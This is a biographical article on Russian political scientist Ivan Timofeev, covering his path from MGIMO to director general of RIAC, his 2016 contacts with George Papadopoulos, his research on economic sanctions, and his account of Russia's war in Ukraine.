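# Ivan Timofeev: career from MGIMO to director general of the Russian International Affairs Council

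## From MGIMO to programme director at RIAC, to 2023

Ivan Nikolaevich Timofeev is a Russian political scientist best known for his studies of economic sanctions. Since 2023 he has headed the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a foreign policy institute in Moscow. Canada sanctioned him that year, and the European Union did the same in 2025.

Timofeev's career before 2023 involved three institutions, all close to the Russian leadership and to one another. His job titles are hard to understand without some idea of what these institutions are.

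The Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO) is the Russian Foreign Ministry's university. The Soviet government founded it in 1944 to train diplomats. It now also trains lawyers, economists, journalists and political scientists, and has its own research centres. Sergey Lavrov, foreign minister since 2004, studied there.

RIAC is much younger. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered its creation in February 2010, and its founders were the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Education and Science, the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs (the main lobby of big business) and the news agency Interfax. Its stated mission is to help Russia prosper through integration into the wider world, and to bring the state, scholars, business and civil society together to find foreign policy solutions. RIAC calls itself an independent non-commercial organisation,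 and its members include academics and businesspeople who hold no office. But because a president ordered its creation and Lavrov, the foreign minister, chairs its board of trustees, it is not independent in the way a private research institute might be.

The Valdai Discussion Club dates from 2004 and is named after the lake near which it first met. It brings Russian and foreign scholars, journalists and former officials together for an annual conference, at which Vladimir Putin speaks and answers questions, and it runs research programmes the rest of the year. A foundation whose founders include RIAC and MGIMO has managed the club since 2014. The American special counsel Robert Mueller (2019), in *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election*, counted Valdai among bodies "part of or associated with the Russian government", and repeated the Washington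 Post's milder description of it as a group close to the foreign policy establishment. The milder description is more accurate, because Valdai is not a state agency, although its standing depends on the access it offers.

### Degrees, dates and early work

Timofeev received a research degree in political science from MGIMO in 2006. The European Leadership Network's *Ivan Timofeev*, a biography from his years as programme director at the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), describes this as a "doctoral degree". RIAC's *Ivan Timofeev*, the current biography on its website, lists a doctorate from MGIMO in 2026.

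Both can be right, because Russia has two research degrees. The first, candidate of sciences, is roughly a PhD, and English-language biographies often call it a doctorate. The second, doctor of sciences, normally requires another, larger dissertation, and many academics never take it. In 2010 Timofeev's author note in MGIMO's journal gave his degree as candidate of political sciences. RIAC's editors gave the same degree in the front matter of his 2025 collection of articles, *Асинхронная многополярность* ("Asynchronous Multipolarity"). By July 2026 RIAC was introducing him as "Doctor of Political Science". His 2006 degree was therefore the lower one, and if he holds the higher one, he received it after the book went to press. RIAC's own pages are the only source for the 2026 date, which still needs to be checked against a record of the defence.

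RIAC's website does not reliably show when he held each title. It lists him as a doctor and as director general beside comments he published in 2018, when he was neither, so the site evidently attaches his current titles to everything he has written.

Sources disagree on his date of birth. Canadian officials list it as 19 May 1980, while the EU gives only the year 1983. Base's *Ivan Nikolaevich Timofeev*, a compilation of sanctions records, has 1 January 1983, which looks like a placeholder used when only the year is known. The 1980 date fits his career better. Russian students of his generation usually left university at about 22 and then spent three years on a candidate's dissertation, so a candidate's degree in 2006 would be ordinary at 26 and very early at 23. He could still have been born in 1983 if he finished his studies unusually young.

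Timofeev's first subject was Russia's political identity after the Soviet Union. MGIMO's press published his monograph on it in 2008, and given the timing, the book may well have grown out of his dissertation. He drew on it for an article in the university's journal, *Российская политическая идентичность сквозь призму интерпретации истории* ("Russian political identity through the prism of the interpretation of history"), which examined how Russians' official account of their own past had changed since the 1980s (Timofeev, 2010). He defined political identity as a combination of the principles by which a community answers the question "who are we?", the ideas that mark it off from significant others, and a shared view of its history. He followed the modernist school in the study of nationalism, which holds that elites construct such identities, but he argued that culture, circumstance and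 the constructions of earlier elites limit what they can construct.

Timofeev saw two layers in the Soviet account of history. The ideological layer divided the past at October 1917. The patriotic layer beneath it honoured whatever had strengthened the state, including tsarist commanders such as Suvorov and Kutuzov. When censorship loosened under Gorbachev, Russians turned first to the Stalin years. The literary monthly *Novy Mir* printed 425,000 copies in 1985 and more than 2.5 million after it published Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago* in 1989. Timofeev thought Soviet identity could have survived a new verdict on Stalin, as a correction, but not a negative verdict on the Revolution, because everything else rested on it. The liberal identity of the 1990s was then based on rejecting the Soviet past. He argued that for people who had lived through that past, this amounted to a society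 denying itself. The patriotic layer lasted into the 2000s, with the victory of 1945 at its centre. He called it a paradox that Russian democracy drew legitimacy from this Soviet remnant.

The article is more persuasive as a history of symbols than as an explanation of political stability. Print runs, holidays and street names show what the state promoted and what people wanted to read, but they do not establish that a revived patriotism held the country together, because incomes also rose and the central government grew stronger in the same years. Timofeev was somewhat sympathetic to the elites of the 2000s, who he thought had apparently found an idea of the state that most citizens could accept.

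Timofeev also had quantitative training. He co-wrote MGIMO's *Political Atlas of the Modern World*, in which a team led by the political scientist Andrei Melville compared 192 countries on statistical indices of statehood, threats, international influence, quality of life and the institutional basis of democracy.

### Programme director

By 2010 Timofeev was an associate professor in MGIMO's department of political theory, a rank he has held since 2009. From 2009 he also ran the Analytical Monitoring Center, a unit of the university's institute for international studies. In 2011 he left the centre to become RIAC's director of programmes but kept his university post.

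The director of programmes at RIAC decides, in large part, what the institute works on. The European Forum Alpbach's *Dr. Ivan Timofeev*, a speaker's biography for the Austrian conference, describes him as responsible for RIAC's "intellectual performance" and for managing its programmes and projects. Some of this is ordinary research management, such as the joint report on the future of US–Russian relations that RIAC published in 2017 with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The rest is closer to diplomacy. RIAC holds what specialists call track one and a half talks, which bring serving officials together with scholars, businesspeople and retired politicians so that each side can test a position without committing its government. Michael McFaul spoke at RIAC while he was the American ambassador in Moscow. People from Russian ministries often attend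 such meetings, so a programme director needs working contacts in the ministries as well as in foreign universities.

From 2015 Timofeev also headed a programme at the Valdai Club. His biographies give it three names: "Euro-Atlantic Security" in the Alpbach forum's version, "Contemporary State" in the European Leadership Network's, and political economy in RIAC's current one. None of the three dates the changes. RIAC's wording could suggest that he has led the political economy programme since 2015, but the Alpbach biography contradicts this. The last name fits his research, which had by then turned to economic sanctions. He meanwhile joined the editorial board of *Comparative Politics*, a Russian academic journal, and his listed publications rose from "more than 80" in the Alpbach biography to more than 100 in RIAC's.

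### The Papadopoulos contacts

In 2016 the semi-official side of this work drew Timofeev into an American criminal investigation. George Papadopoulos, a young energy consultant, advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign on foreign policy from March to early October of that year. In Rome in mid-March, he met Joseph Mifsud, a Maltese professor who taught in London. Mifsud seemed uninterested until he heard about the campaign job, then offered to introduce Papadopoulos to people with Russian government connections. On 11 April Mifsud wrote that he was about to fly to Moscow for a Valdai meeting and other meetings at the Duma, the lower house of parliament.

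On 18 April, Mifsud, who was in Russia, introduced Papadopoulos to Timofeev by email. CNN (2018) reported that Mifsud and Timofeev appeared together the next day on a panel about global energy. It is unclear how well the two knew each other, but Defense One (2017) wrote that they were acquainted "at least in passing".

Papadopoulos and Timofeev then talked for several weeks, over Skype and by email, about the groundwork for a possible meeting between the campaign and Russian officials. On 22 April Timofeev thanked Papadopoulos for "an extensive talk" and suggested that they meet in London or Moscow. Papadopoulos preferred London, with the Russian ambassador present. Three days later Timofeev said he had just spoken to Igor Ivanov, RIAC's president and a former foreign minister, and passed on Ivanov's advice on arranging a visit to Moscow. On 4 May he wrote, "I have just talked to my colleagues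 from the MFA" (the Ministry of Foreign Affairs). He said they were open to cooperation and that one option was for Papadopoulos to have a meeting at the ministry's North America desk.

Papadopoulos forwarded this email to the campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, on the day it came, and to the campaign's national co-chair, Sam Clovis, the next day. On 21 May he sent it to Paul Manafort, another senior official, under the heading "Request from Russia to meet Mr. Trump". Manafort forwarded it to a colleague, commenting that somebody junior should tell the Russians that Trump was not making such trips. In June Papadopoulos told the campaign that the Russian ministry itself had been in touch and asked whether a representative could come in Trump's place. He offered to go "off the record". In August Clovis encouraged him and another adviser to travel if they could. Neither the trip nor the meeting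 took place.

The last exchanges in Mueller's account date from July 2016, when Papadopoulos asked Timofeev over Facebook whether he had heard of Sergei Millian. Timofeev had not heard of Millian, a Belarusian-born businessman who had approached Papadopoulos and claimed inside knowledge of Russian politics.

The contacts became important to the FBI because of a conversation in which Timofeev took no part. On 26 April, over breakfast in a London hotel, Mifsud told Papadopoulos that the Russians had "dirt" on Hillary Clinton in the form of thousands of emails. Mifsud had just returned from Moscow, where he said he had met high-level officials and learned of the material. Mueller does not name Timofeev as Mifsud's source, and in his account of the exchanges Timofeev never mentions emails, hacking or damaging information. He lists Timofeev among the "MFA-affiliated individuals" with whom Papadopoulos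 connected on LinkedIn. He also reports that Papadopoulos believed an unknown third party was listening to one of their Skype calls, because Timofeev spoke in an official manner and there were odd noises on the line. Only Papadopoulos's word supports that suspicion. Mueller cautions in his introduction that where he did not establish a fact, there may still have been some evidence of it. He therefore does not formally clear Timofeev of involvement with the emails, but he does not accuse him of it either.

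It is harder to establish how close Timofeev was to the ministry. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of the Offense* (2017), which lists the facts Papadopoulos accepted when he pleaded guilty, calls Timofeev the "Russian MFA Connection" and says that he himself told Papadopoulos of his ties to the ministry. Mueller's later account says that Mifsud described Timofeev as connected to the ministry, but its footnote cites the paragraph of the earlier document in which Timofeev makes the claim. The error matters little, because Timofeev's own email about his "colleagues" shows that he could take an enquiry to the ministry and come back with an answer. The email does not show that he was an official, as some early press reports said, or that the ministry had asked him to approach the campaign.

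Timofeev and RIAC gave their account before either document was public. The Washington Post wrote about the contacts in August 2017, and Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow foreign policy journal, published RIAC's reply. RIAC said that Papadopoulos had made the approach and raised the idea of a visit by Trump or his team. It said it had asked for an official request, partly to find out how serious he was and partly because it understood that American law and custom limit candidates' foreign contacts. According to RIAC, no request came, and it "did not consider the issue of a possible visit". Timofeev gave much the same account in an interview with Igor Kryuchkov for the news site Gazeta.ru. He said the enquiry was routine and that he had explained more than once that a letter about an academic visit should go to RIAC, and one about a political visit to the Foreign Ministry or the embassy in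 Washington. He also said that hardly anyone he worked with expected Trump to win. He told CNN that he had left the door open to Papadopoulos, but "we did not take it seriously".

Much of this agrees with the American evidence. Papadopoulos had been looking for a way to Moscow since March, well before he heard of Timofeev. He was also an unreliable go-between, having told the campaign in March that he had met the Russian ambassador and Putin's niece when he had met neither. But RIAC's claim that it never considered a visit is hard to reconcile with the emails. Within about two weeks of the introduction, its programme director had consulted its president and the Foreign Ministry and returned with a concrete offer. This went beyond courtesy, even if everyone involved would have insisted on a formal letter before going further.

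The two sides also give different accounts of what happened in June. Papadopoulos wrote to Lewandowski that the ministry had asked for a substitute if Trump could not travel. According to Timofeev, Papadopoulos reported that the campaign was not interested and then put himself forward. Given Papadopoulos's record, Timofeev's version is more likely, though he too had reasons to play down his part.

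Papadopoulos got into legal trouble for concealing these contacts. When FBI agents interviewed him on 27 January 2017 and asked whether he had met any Russian nationals, or anyone with a Russian accent, during the campaign, he did not mention Timofeev. In February, the day after a second interview, he deactivated the Facebook account that held their messages. He pleaded guilty to making false statements that October, and in September 2018 a judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison, a $9,500 fine and 200 hours of community service.

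Prosecutors had left Timofeev's name out of the court papers, but the Associated Press obtained the emails and identified him within days of the plea becoming public, according to PBS's *AP confirms identity of 2 Papadopoulos contacts* (2017). Two unnamed sources told CNN that Mueller's investigators stopped and questioned him at an American airport in 2017. He denied colluding with anyone over the election and said the affair had convinced him that "unprofessionalism" harms countries more than hidden plans do. He remained RIAC's programme director until 2023, when he succeeded Andrey Kortunov as director general.

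## His research on economic sanctions

RIAC has studied sanctions in depth since 2017, according to the web page of its project *The Sanctions Against Russia*, which Timofeev co-manages. He wrote or co-wrote more than twenty articles in the 2023 edition of RIAC's reader on the subject. Much of this work examines why companies around the world obey American sanctions out of fear, even when their own governments object, while sanctions rarely make a hostile state change course.

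### Sanctions as a political concept

Timofeev set out his basic idea in *Экономические санкции как политическое понятие* ("Economic sanctions as a political concept"), a 2018 article in MGIMO's journal. He wrote that lawyers study the content of sanctions laws and economists study their effects on countries, industries and firms, but both overlook the political function of sanctions. He defined sanctions as an instrument of domination that one or more states (the initiators) use to put economic pressure on another (the target) and make it change its political course. He took the term "domination" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it to mean one party's ability to impose its will on another.

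One state can dominate another only if the two are unequal. All states are equally sovereign in law, but a state much richer than its target can absorb the cost of sanctions and has little to fear from retaliation. For this argument, Timofeev relied on the field's standard dataset, by the American economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues. Of its 174 cases from the twentieth century, the United States started 109, the United Nations 20, Britain 16, the European Union 14, and the Soviet Union or Russia 13.

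Timofeev also uses political purpose to distinguish sanctions from trade wars, a distinction he borrowed from the political scientist Robert Pape. A government fights a trade war to win better terms for its own firms, and those firms usually lobby for it. With sanctions the government takes the lead and accepts economic losses, and business has to adjust.

Timofeev classified sanctions by aim and by instrument, again following Hufbauer. An initiator may want to weaken the target's armed forces, deter or stop an attack, bring down a government, or obtain a more modest concession, such as a settlement over seized property. Regime change was the most common aim, with 80 of the 174 cases, while modest demands accounted for 43. The instruments are trade restrictions and financial ones. A target can usually get round a trade ban through middlemen, at a higher price. Financial sanctions are harder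 to escape because so much of the world's business is done in dollars, and investors from third countries also stay away for fear of losing the American market. In Hufbauer's figures, trade sanctions cost the target 0.7% of national income on average and financial sanctions 1.7%. When initiators used both and also froze assets, the cost was 4.3%.

Timofeev wrote that the United States and the EU regard unilateral sanctions as lawful, while Russia, China and many developing countries accept only those imposed by the UN Security Council. He was closer to the second view, but concluded that in practice political expediency outweighs law and ethics, and that a country's best insurance is its own strength. Elsewhere, he listed the Western measures against Russia among attempts to deter an attack, but described the background in less detached terms as a "civil war in Ukraine", which leaves out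 Russia's part in the fighting.

Under this definition, sanctions that ruin a bank but don't change the target's policy have failed, because damage is only a means. By 2023 Timofeev had loosened this standard, writing that damage can be an aim in itself, because it weakens the target, and that sanctions also serve as political signals. Sanctions on Russia could therefore succeed by his later standard even if they failed by the 2018 one.

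### Scenarios for Russia

Timofeev applied these ideas to Russia in a series of RIAC reports. *The Sanctions Against Russia: Escalation Scenarios and Countermeasures* sorts sanctions by type, discusses their legitimacy, explains how the American measures against Russia differed from the European ones, and offers practical recommendations.

The gap between US and EU sanctions policy was central to Timofeev's forecasts. In another RIAC paper, he argued that the most important factor would be Washington's effort to bring EU sanctions closer to American law, or "under the American denominator". If the EU kept only its existing measures, new American sanctions might be unilateral and so less effective, but if it joined in, the pressure on Russia would be consolidated.

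An article in Russia in Global Affairs on Russia's new counter-sanctions law drew policy conclusions from the same gap. It warned against treating the Europeans as "Washington's vassals", because the EU had not gone beyond its Ukraine-related measures while the Americans kept finding new grounds for sanctions. It likened answering American financial sanctions with trade restrictions to using a slingshot against an elephant. For the long term, it recommended that Russia build payment systems outside the dollar, above all with China, make trade with third countries too valuable for them to give up, and press the legal case against unilateral sanctions.

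For a while, escalation looked unlikely. In a 2020 brief, Timofeev and the analyst Yulia Sokolshchik judged that the use of sanctions had become more stable and that new ones did limited damage. They thought the measures then in force were unlikely to derail an economy of Russia's size but could cause "grave problems" for individual companies and projects.

The invasion of February 2022 led to the joint pressure described in that brief, but on a far larger scale. In the RIAC reader, Vladimir Gerasimov and two co-authors used data from the news agency Interfax to count the Russian people and organisations on Western sanctions lists. They found 1,126 in mid-February and 3,590 at the end of the year. They also found that the EU had almost overtaken the United States in the number of sanctions it imposed.

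### Counting events

Numbers like these depend on what the researcher counts. Hufbauer's dataset treats one country's whole sanctions campaign against another as a single case. That worked well enough when a typical sanction was an embargo, but it works badly for targeted sanctions, where a government adds names to a list month after month, grants exemptions, fines violators and sometimes removes a name.

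Timofeev built a database of sanctions events at RIAC and described it in 2023 in *Как исследовать политику санкций?* ("How to study the policy of sanctions?"). An event is a single act, such as a new decree, an extension, an exemption, a criminal charge or an official statement. The coder works from published documents, mostly those of the governments concerned, and keeps a second link to each because White House pages can move when a president leaves office.

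The EU's first asset freezes over Crimea show how the scheme works. His published totals begin in 2020, but the same variables fit the earlier measure:

| Variable | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 17 March 2014 |
| Initiator | European Union |
| Target country | Russia |
| Separate issue, such as terrorism or drug trafficking | None |
| Type of measure | Blocking financial sanctions (an asset freeze) |
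| Number of targets | 21 people |
| Stated reason | Threats to Ukraine's territorial integrity |
| Legal basis | Council Regulation 269/2014 |
| Direction | Negative |
| Source | Text of the regulation, with a back-up link |

An event is negative if it imposes, prolongs or enforces sanctions, positive if it lifts or softens them, and neutral if it changes nothing, as with guidance to business. Most entries can be filled in mechanically, but identifying the target takes judgement, because several of the 21 people listed were politicians in Crimea. Each later EU decision to add people under the same regulation would count as a new event, whereas Hufbauer's method would group all the decisions into one case.

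For 2020–2022 Timofeev recorded 3,090 events. The United States accounted for 1,420, the EU for 448 and Britain for 430. Russia, which the database also treats as an initiator, had 131 and China 36. Within the American total, the Treasury was responsible for 742 events, the State Department for 142, the Commerce Department for 140 and the Justice Department for 116. (He put the Treasury's share at 49.79%. In fact 742 is 52% of 1,420, and his percentages fit a total of about 1,490, so there is a slip somewhere. The ranking is the same either way.)

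He compared his procedure to opening a matryoshka, the Russian nesting doll. A researcher starts with all the events, narrows them to one country, then to one ministry, and ends with a single case. Of the Justice Department's 116 events, for instance, 36 concerned Iran and 19 Russia, and a researcher could then study a single prosecution, such as the one over an attempt to ship an American turbine to Russia. The dataset helps the researcher find patterns and judge whether a case is typical, but only the case study can show how people made a decision or why a scheme to evade sanctions failed. Timofeev thought working in the other direction was much harder, because separate case studies can rarely be combined into a dataset.

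Timofeev did not dismiss case studies. Pape had re-examined the cases that Hufbauer counted as successes and argued that many were not, which counting alone would not have revealed.

Timofeev built a smaller database on the US Congress because new sanctions bills were moving the Russian stock market and investors needed to know how many would pass. In his first results, only 4.3% became law, and almost all of those had sponsors from both parties. More than a third of the bills he collected for 2019–2021 targeted China, Russia or Iran.

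### Why companies obey

Timofeev's most striking figures concern the US Treasury's fines on firms that broke its sanctions. They relate to a question he had raised in a 2019 article on whether the world was unipolar or multipolar, which asked why China and the EU, despite their huge economies, could not use economic pressure as the United States did. He pointed to American dominance in finance and the slowness of the UN, but also noted that governments often criticise American sanctions while their companies mostly comply.

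Timofeev was the sole author of a 2019 study of 205 American sanctions enforcement cases. By 2023 his dataset held 270 cases over 14 years, taken from the US Treasury's accounts of its investigations. He coded each case by date, size of fine, the firm's industry and nationality, and any aggravating or mitigating circumstances, such as intent or cooperation. Banks and payment systems made up 78 of the cases and paid $5.294 billion in fines. The other 192 companies paid a total of $417 million.

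The 33 American banks paid only $123.8 million in total, an average of under $4 million each, while the foreign banks paid an average of about $115 million. Five European banks, from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland, paid $3.3 billion.

The totals alone cannot establish discrimination against foreigners. Most violations in the dataset were unintentional, caused by staff errors or faulty software, and Timofeev noted that deliberate ones drew in the Justice Department and cost firms far more. If the five European banks had deliberately hidden payments, that could explain much of the difference. A fair comparison would match American and foreign banks with similar offences, the kind of case study he recommends as the next step.

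These fines also differ from secondary sanctions in the strict sense. A fine punishes a firm for breaking American rules that already applied to it, often because a payment passed through the United States, while secondary sanctions hit a third-country firm for dealing with a sanctioned party and can cut it off from the dollar altogether. Both work largely through fear, which leads banks to turn away lawful Russian business to be safe. Timofeev calls this excessive compliance.

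He later added that firms do not repeat violations after the Treasury fines them. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because a list of punished firms can only show that the Treasury did not catch them again.

### The Political Atlas proposal

In 2024 Timofeev returned to the *Political Atlas*, the statistical comparison of countries that he had co-written. MGIMO and the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, were preparing a second version. In *Как исследовать политику санкций в проекте «Политический атлас современного мира 2.0»?* ("How to study the policy of sanctions in the project 'Political Atlas of the Modern World 2.0'?"), Timofeev (2024) pointed out that the first version had measured military power in some detail but ignored economic coercion.

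He proposed two yes-or-no variables. One, for the index of threats, would record whether a country is under sanctions from the United States, other members of the G7 or the EU. He limited it to these sanctions because they are public, whereas Iran does not publish a full list of its own and China sometimes applies pressure informally. He admitted that this makes threats in the index seem to come only from the West.

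The other variable would go into the index of international influence. A country would score "yes" if it, or an organisation it belongs to, has a legal mechanism for imposing unilateral sanctions and has used it within five years. Malta, as a member of the EU, would therefore get the same score as the United States. Timofeev accepted this odd result because he considered the alternative worse. Counting only EU members that also impose their own sanctions would have favoured Poland and the Baltic states. The atlas also already gave Romania the same score as the United States for having modern fighter aircraft.

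The article is more useful for its account of the problems with counting sanctions. A sanctions list gives a junior officer and a major bank one line each. Timofeev argued that blocking Venezuela's state oil company, PdVSA, should outweigh the sanctions on all the country's politicians combined. Popular tallies ignore such differences. Introducing an interview with him in 2026, the Chinese news site Guancha put American and European sanctions on Russia at more than 30,000, a figure that is a poor measure of the harm they do. The objection also applies to Timofeev's own database, which counts a freeze on a central bank's reserves and a freeze on one official's savings as one event each. Perhaps for this reason, he suggested a separate database, limited to initiators and their targets, that would track political results and the behaviour of business.

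### Have the sanctions on Russia worked?

Timofeev argues that Russia can adapt to sanctions. He wrote in the 2024 article that Russia's experience shows sanctions cannot bring down the economy of a major power, even one with a fairly small share of world output.

Timofeev (2022) accepted in *Sanctions on Russia* that sanctions had hit every key sector of the economy. In *The Illusion of "Smart" Sanctions*, Timofeev, Arapova and Nikitina (2024) argued that supposedly "smart" sanctions on named persons spread well beyond them, with economic, political, legal and psychological effects on people and firms outside the lists. When a government blocks a country's largest companies, naming only those companies does little to spare everyone else.

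He was more pessimistic before the war. In December 2021 he argued that an invasion would harm Russia far more than it could benefit it, and that sanctions combined with heavy casualties might even destabilise the government, according to MEMRI (2021), an American institute that translates foreign media. His later confidence therefore came partly from how events turned out.

This view also matches the official line. In the preface to the RIAC reader, the Finance Ministry official in charge of dealing with foreign restrictions wrote that massive pressure had failed to break or isolate the Russian economy. Timofeev may still be right, but his agreement with the government is a reason to look for support from other sources.

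Vasily Astrov writes in *Why is Russia so resilient to sanctions?* (2026) that the Russian economy has done better than most people expected. He works at wiiw, a research institute in Vienna, and regularly advises the European Commission, so he has no obvious motive to flatter Moscow. Even before the war, CNAS's *Russia Sanctions* (2018), testimony to the US Senate from a Washington think tank, found that Russia had "largely adjusted" to the 2014 measures, apart from trouble on its financial markets whenever new ones were imposed.

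But beating the forecasts of early 2022 doesn't show that Russia escaped damage, because those forecasts may have been too gloomy. The damage should be measured against how the economy would have done without sanctions, and an economy can grow every year and still fall well behind that. War spending makes the comparison harder, because a tank adds to national output in the year it is built but does nothing for living standards afterwards.

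One argument that sanctions did more damage is that they weakened Russia's financial buffers. *Down But Not Out*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, explains that Russia used to save its oil income whenever the price rose above a set level. This steadied the rouble and built up a fund to draw on in bad years such as 2020. The West then froze the central bank's foreign reserves, including part of that fund, which left Russia less able to smooth out swings in its currency. Europe's retreat from Russian oil and the Western cap on its price further hurt the budget.

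Buyers elsewhere took much of the oil, but they are vulnerable too. In late 2025, after new American sanctions, India's largest refiners were reportedly seeking to revise their contracts with Russian suppliers or had already cut their purchases, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Grapples With Western Hydrocarbon Sanctions*. Russian experts thought it unrealistic that India would stop buying, while Indian experts thought the trade might become impossible. Timofeev's work on fines gives reason to take the Indian experts' concern seriously, regardless of the Indian government's position.

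The sanctions have hurt Russia, and Timofeev is right that they have not caused a collapse. But "can adapt" is too broad, since it could describe any amount of damage short of that. His event data cannot show how much damage there was, because they record government decisions and don't measure Russians' losses.

His claims about policy are better supported. Stulberg and Darsey (2020), two American political scientists, wrote that Western sanctions had not made Russia return Crimea, fully implement the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, admit guilt for the Skripal poisoning, stop supporting Assad in Syria, or refrain from meddling in elections. Two years later Russia invaded Ukraine. In November 2025, Timofeev still expected the fighting to continue while both sides sought a better negotiating position (*New Sanctions as a Political Signal*, 2025).

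Defenders of sanctions can reasonably reply that nobody can observe the offensives Russia might have launched without them. Hybrid CoE's *Sanctions against Russia* (2022), from a European centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats, called the measures of 2014 a partial success. It blamed their limits partly on delay, because they came months after Russia had acted, too late to make Western threats credible. But the deterrence argument is hard to sustain after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The historical odds were also poor, since only about a third of the sanctions in Hufbauer's data reached their goal, and Timofeev notes that sanctions work better against allies than against adversaries.

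The effect of sanctions on Russia's armed forces is the hardest to judge. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Closing the Gaps*, a paper that favours tighter sanctions, reports that military spending took a record 33% of the Russian budget in 2025. Sanctions did not stop the state from paying for the war, but they may have reduced what it gets for the money, because components bought through several middlemen cost more and may be worse. The budget share doesn't show this, so a proper test would compare prices, production and the quality of weapons.

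Timofeev expected Western governments in 2024 to put systematic pressure on firms in third countries to stop working with Russia, especially in industrial supplies and technology. His forecast suggests that sanctions might hurt the Russian military most in these areas. China has not joined the American sanctions on Russia, but he says its banks and large companies handle Russian business with great caution.

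## Director general of RIAC and his views on Russia and the West

Timofeev became director general of RIAC in the spring of 2023. Its members met on 14 March with the election of a president and a director general on the agenda, according to RIAC's *General Meeting*, a web page about its governing body. RIAC's *News* reports that by 11 May he was speaking as director general at a legal forum in St Petersburg. The members probably chose him in March, though he may have started some weeks later. His predecessor, Andrey Kortunov, had run the institute since 2011 and stayed on as academic director until 2025, according to PIR Center's *Andrey Kortunov*, a biography from a Moscow think tank that Kortunov advises.

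Kortunov had also been elected, according to the Wilson Center's *Andrey Kortunov*. RIAC's members elect the director general, and those named in its *Annual Report 2023* include Lavrov, Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov and his foreign policy aide Yuri Ushakov, along with university rectors, bankers, newspaper editors and independent-minded scholars such as the arms control specialist Alexei Arbatov. Although their vote is not a government appointment, a candidate whom the Foreign Ministry opposed would have had little chance. Between general meetings, a smaller presidium approves the work plans, structure and staffing, as it did in May 2023.

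The director general works under RIAC's president. Igor Ivanov, the former foreign minister whom Timofeev had consulted about Papadopoulos, stepped down as president at his own request on 31 March 2026, and the general meeting elected Dmitry Trenin to replace him. Trenin had headed the Moscow centre of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, until 2022.

### RIAC's work and money

RIAC called 2023 a year of "serious restructuring", citing the upheaval in world politics and a review of its own first twelve years. The changes cannot all be attributed to Timofeev, since the presidium approves the plans, but he argued for the same direction in his own writing. In April 2023 he wrote that the break with the West looked irreversible and that Russia had no alternative to closer ties with the "world majority", the Russian term for the countries outside the Western camp. He also warned against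 expecting these countries to solve all of Russia's problems.

The Eurasian Economic Union, a customs and trade bloc of five former Soviet states, was central to RIAC's programme. RIAC ran expert seminars alongside the meetings of the bloc's prime ministers and sent the Russian economy ministry draft proposals for its next strategic plan. RIAC's yearly conference with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences returned to Beijing for the first time since the pandemic. In India, where RIAC already had ties with the Indian Council of World Affairs, it added Gateway House in Mumbai as a partner on economics and energy and the Synergia Foundation in Bangalore as a partner on technology. It also prepared papers and seminars for the Russia–Africa summit. Themes that ran across all the regions included sanctions, technology policy, climate, nuclear weapons and migration.

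Timofeev co-wrote one of that year's reports, on the English-language websites of Russian universities. For the same project, RIAC and the science ministry surveyed more than 5,000 Chinese and Indian students in Russia. Presenting the results, he said universities now urgently needed websites in Chinese.

RIAC still had Western contacts in 2023. In late March it held a round table in Istanbul with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and an online discussion of Russia–NATO relations, the sixth that year. Its programme shifted east faster than its readership did. Traffic to its website rose by almost 70% in 2023, to about 31 million sessions, of which 65% came from Russia, 13% from the United States, under 2% from China and under 1% from India. Some of the sessions recorded as American may have come from Russians using a VPN, but the shares for China and India are low either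 way.

RIAC gets its money from a subsidy, membership dues, business activity and donations. The annual report lists the four amounts as 84.9 million, 3.35 million, 2.08 million and 0.15 million roubles, under a heading for 2022, the year before Timofeev took over. The largest amount is 94% of the total and is most likely the subsidy, which in Russian usage means money from the state budget. It is less clear which of the smaller amounts belongs to which source. If the subsidy is the largest amount, RIAC could not survive long without the state, even with dues from corporate members such as Lukoil, Severstal and the arms conglomerate Rostec.

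### How he explains the war

Timofeev was writing about the troubled relations between Russia and the West well before he ran RIAC. In the summer of 2018 he published two articles, "Russia and U.S.: no common language for experts?" and "The West and Russia: logic of punishment?" In December 2021, about two months before Russia invaded Ukraine, he warned that an invasion would not be worthwhile.

Timofeev gave his fullest account of the war's causes in about 2024, in *The New Balance of Power, Adequacy of Elites and Western Sanctions*, an interview with Oleg Yanovsky. He said that when the Soviet Union collapsed, Moscow accepted the new borders on the assumption that the former republics would be friendly or at least neutral. He considered this assumption a mistake but did not blame the leaders of 1991, who faced economic catastrophe and badly needed to cut military spending. In his view,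 Western governments then took Russia's weakness as permission to ignore its interests, and spoke of equal and indivisible security while NATO expanded eastwards.

Russia began to lose patience in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia. Timofeev still saw several honest attempts to repair relations after that, including Putin's speech to the German parliament in 2001, Russian support for the American war on terrorism and President Medvedev's proposal for a European security treaty. He conceded that the proposal had flaws, but thought the West had ignored it "rather cynically". After 2014, when Russia took Crimea and fighting began in the Donbas, Ukraine became the focus of all these grievances. He said few people in the West believed that Russia would dare to "surgically remove that ...".

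In an essay written at the end of 2022, Timofeev also described an economic grievance. He wrote that Russia had become a supplier of raw materials on the edge of a Western-centred economy, and that its companies had sought a more equal relationship by trying to buy into Opel and Airbus, without success. Moscow, he wrote, also came to see the revolutions in neighbouring states as the "hacking" of their political systems. In his metaphor, Russia banged its fist on the table in 2014 and overturned it in 2022, along with all the cards and chessmen. He described Russia's motives as mainly ones of security, with some element of the "Russian world" (the idea of a community of Russian speakers beyond the border) and of historical opposition to Nazism.

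This explains why Moscow was hostile but is less useful for explaining why it invaded, since all these grievances already existed in December 2021, when Timofeev judged that the consequences of an invasion would be too damaging. Even if the grievances were real, war could still be a bad way to settle them. His account also presents Ukrainians mostly as people acted on by others, though Ukraine's law kept the country out of military alliances when Russia seized Crimea, and parliament dropped that rule only at the end of 2014. Another reason to read him with caution is that Russian law has punished "discrediting" the armed forces since March 2022, so a scholar in his position could hardly repeat in public what he had written in December 2021.

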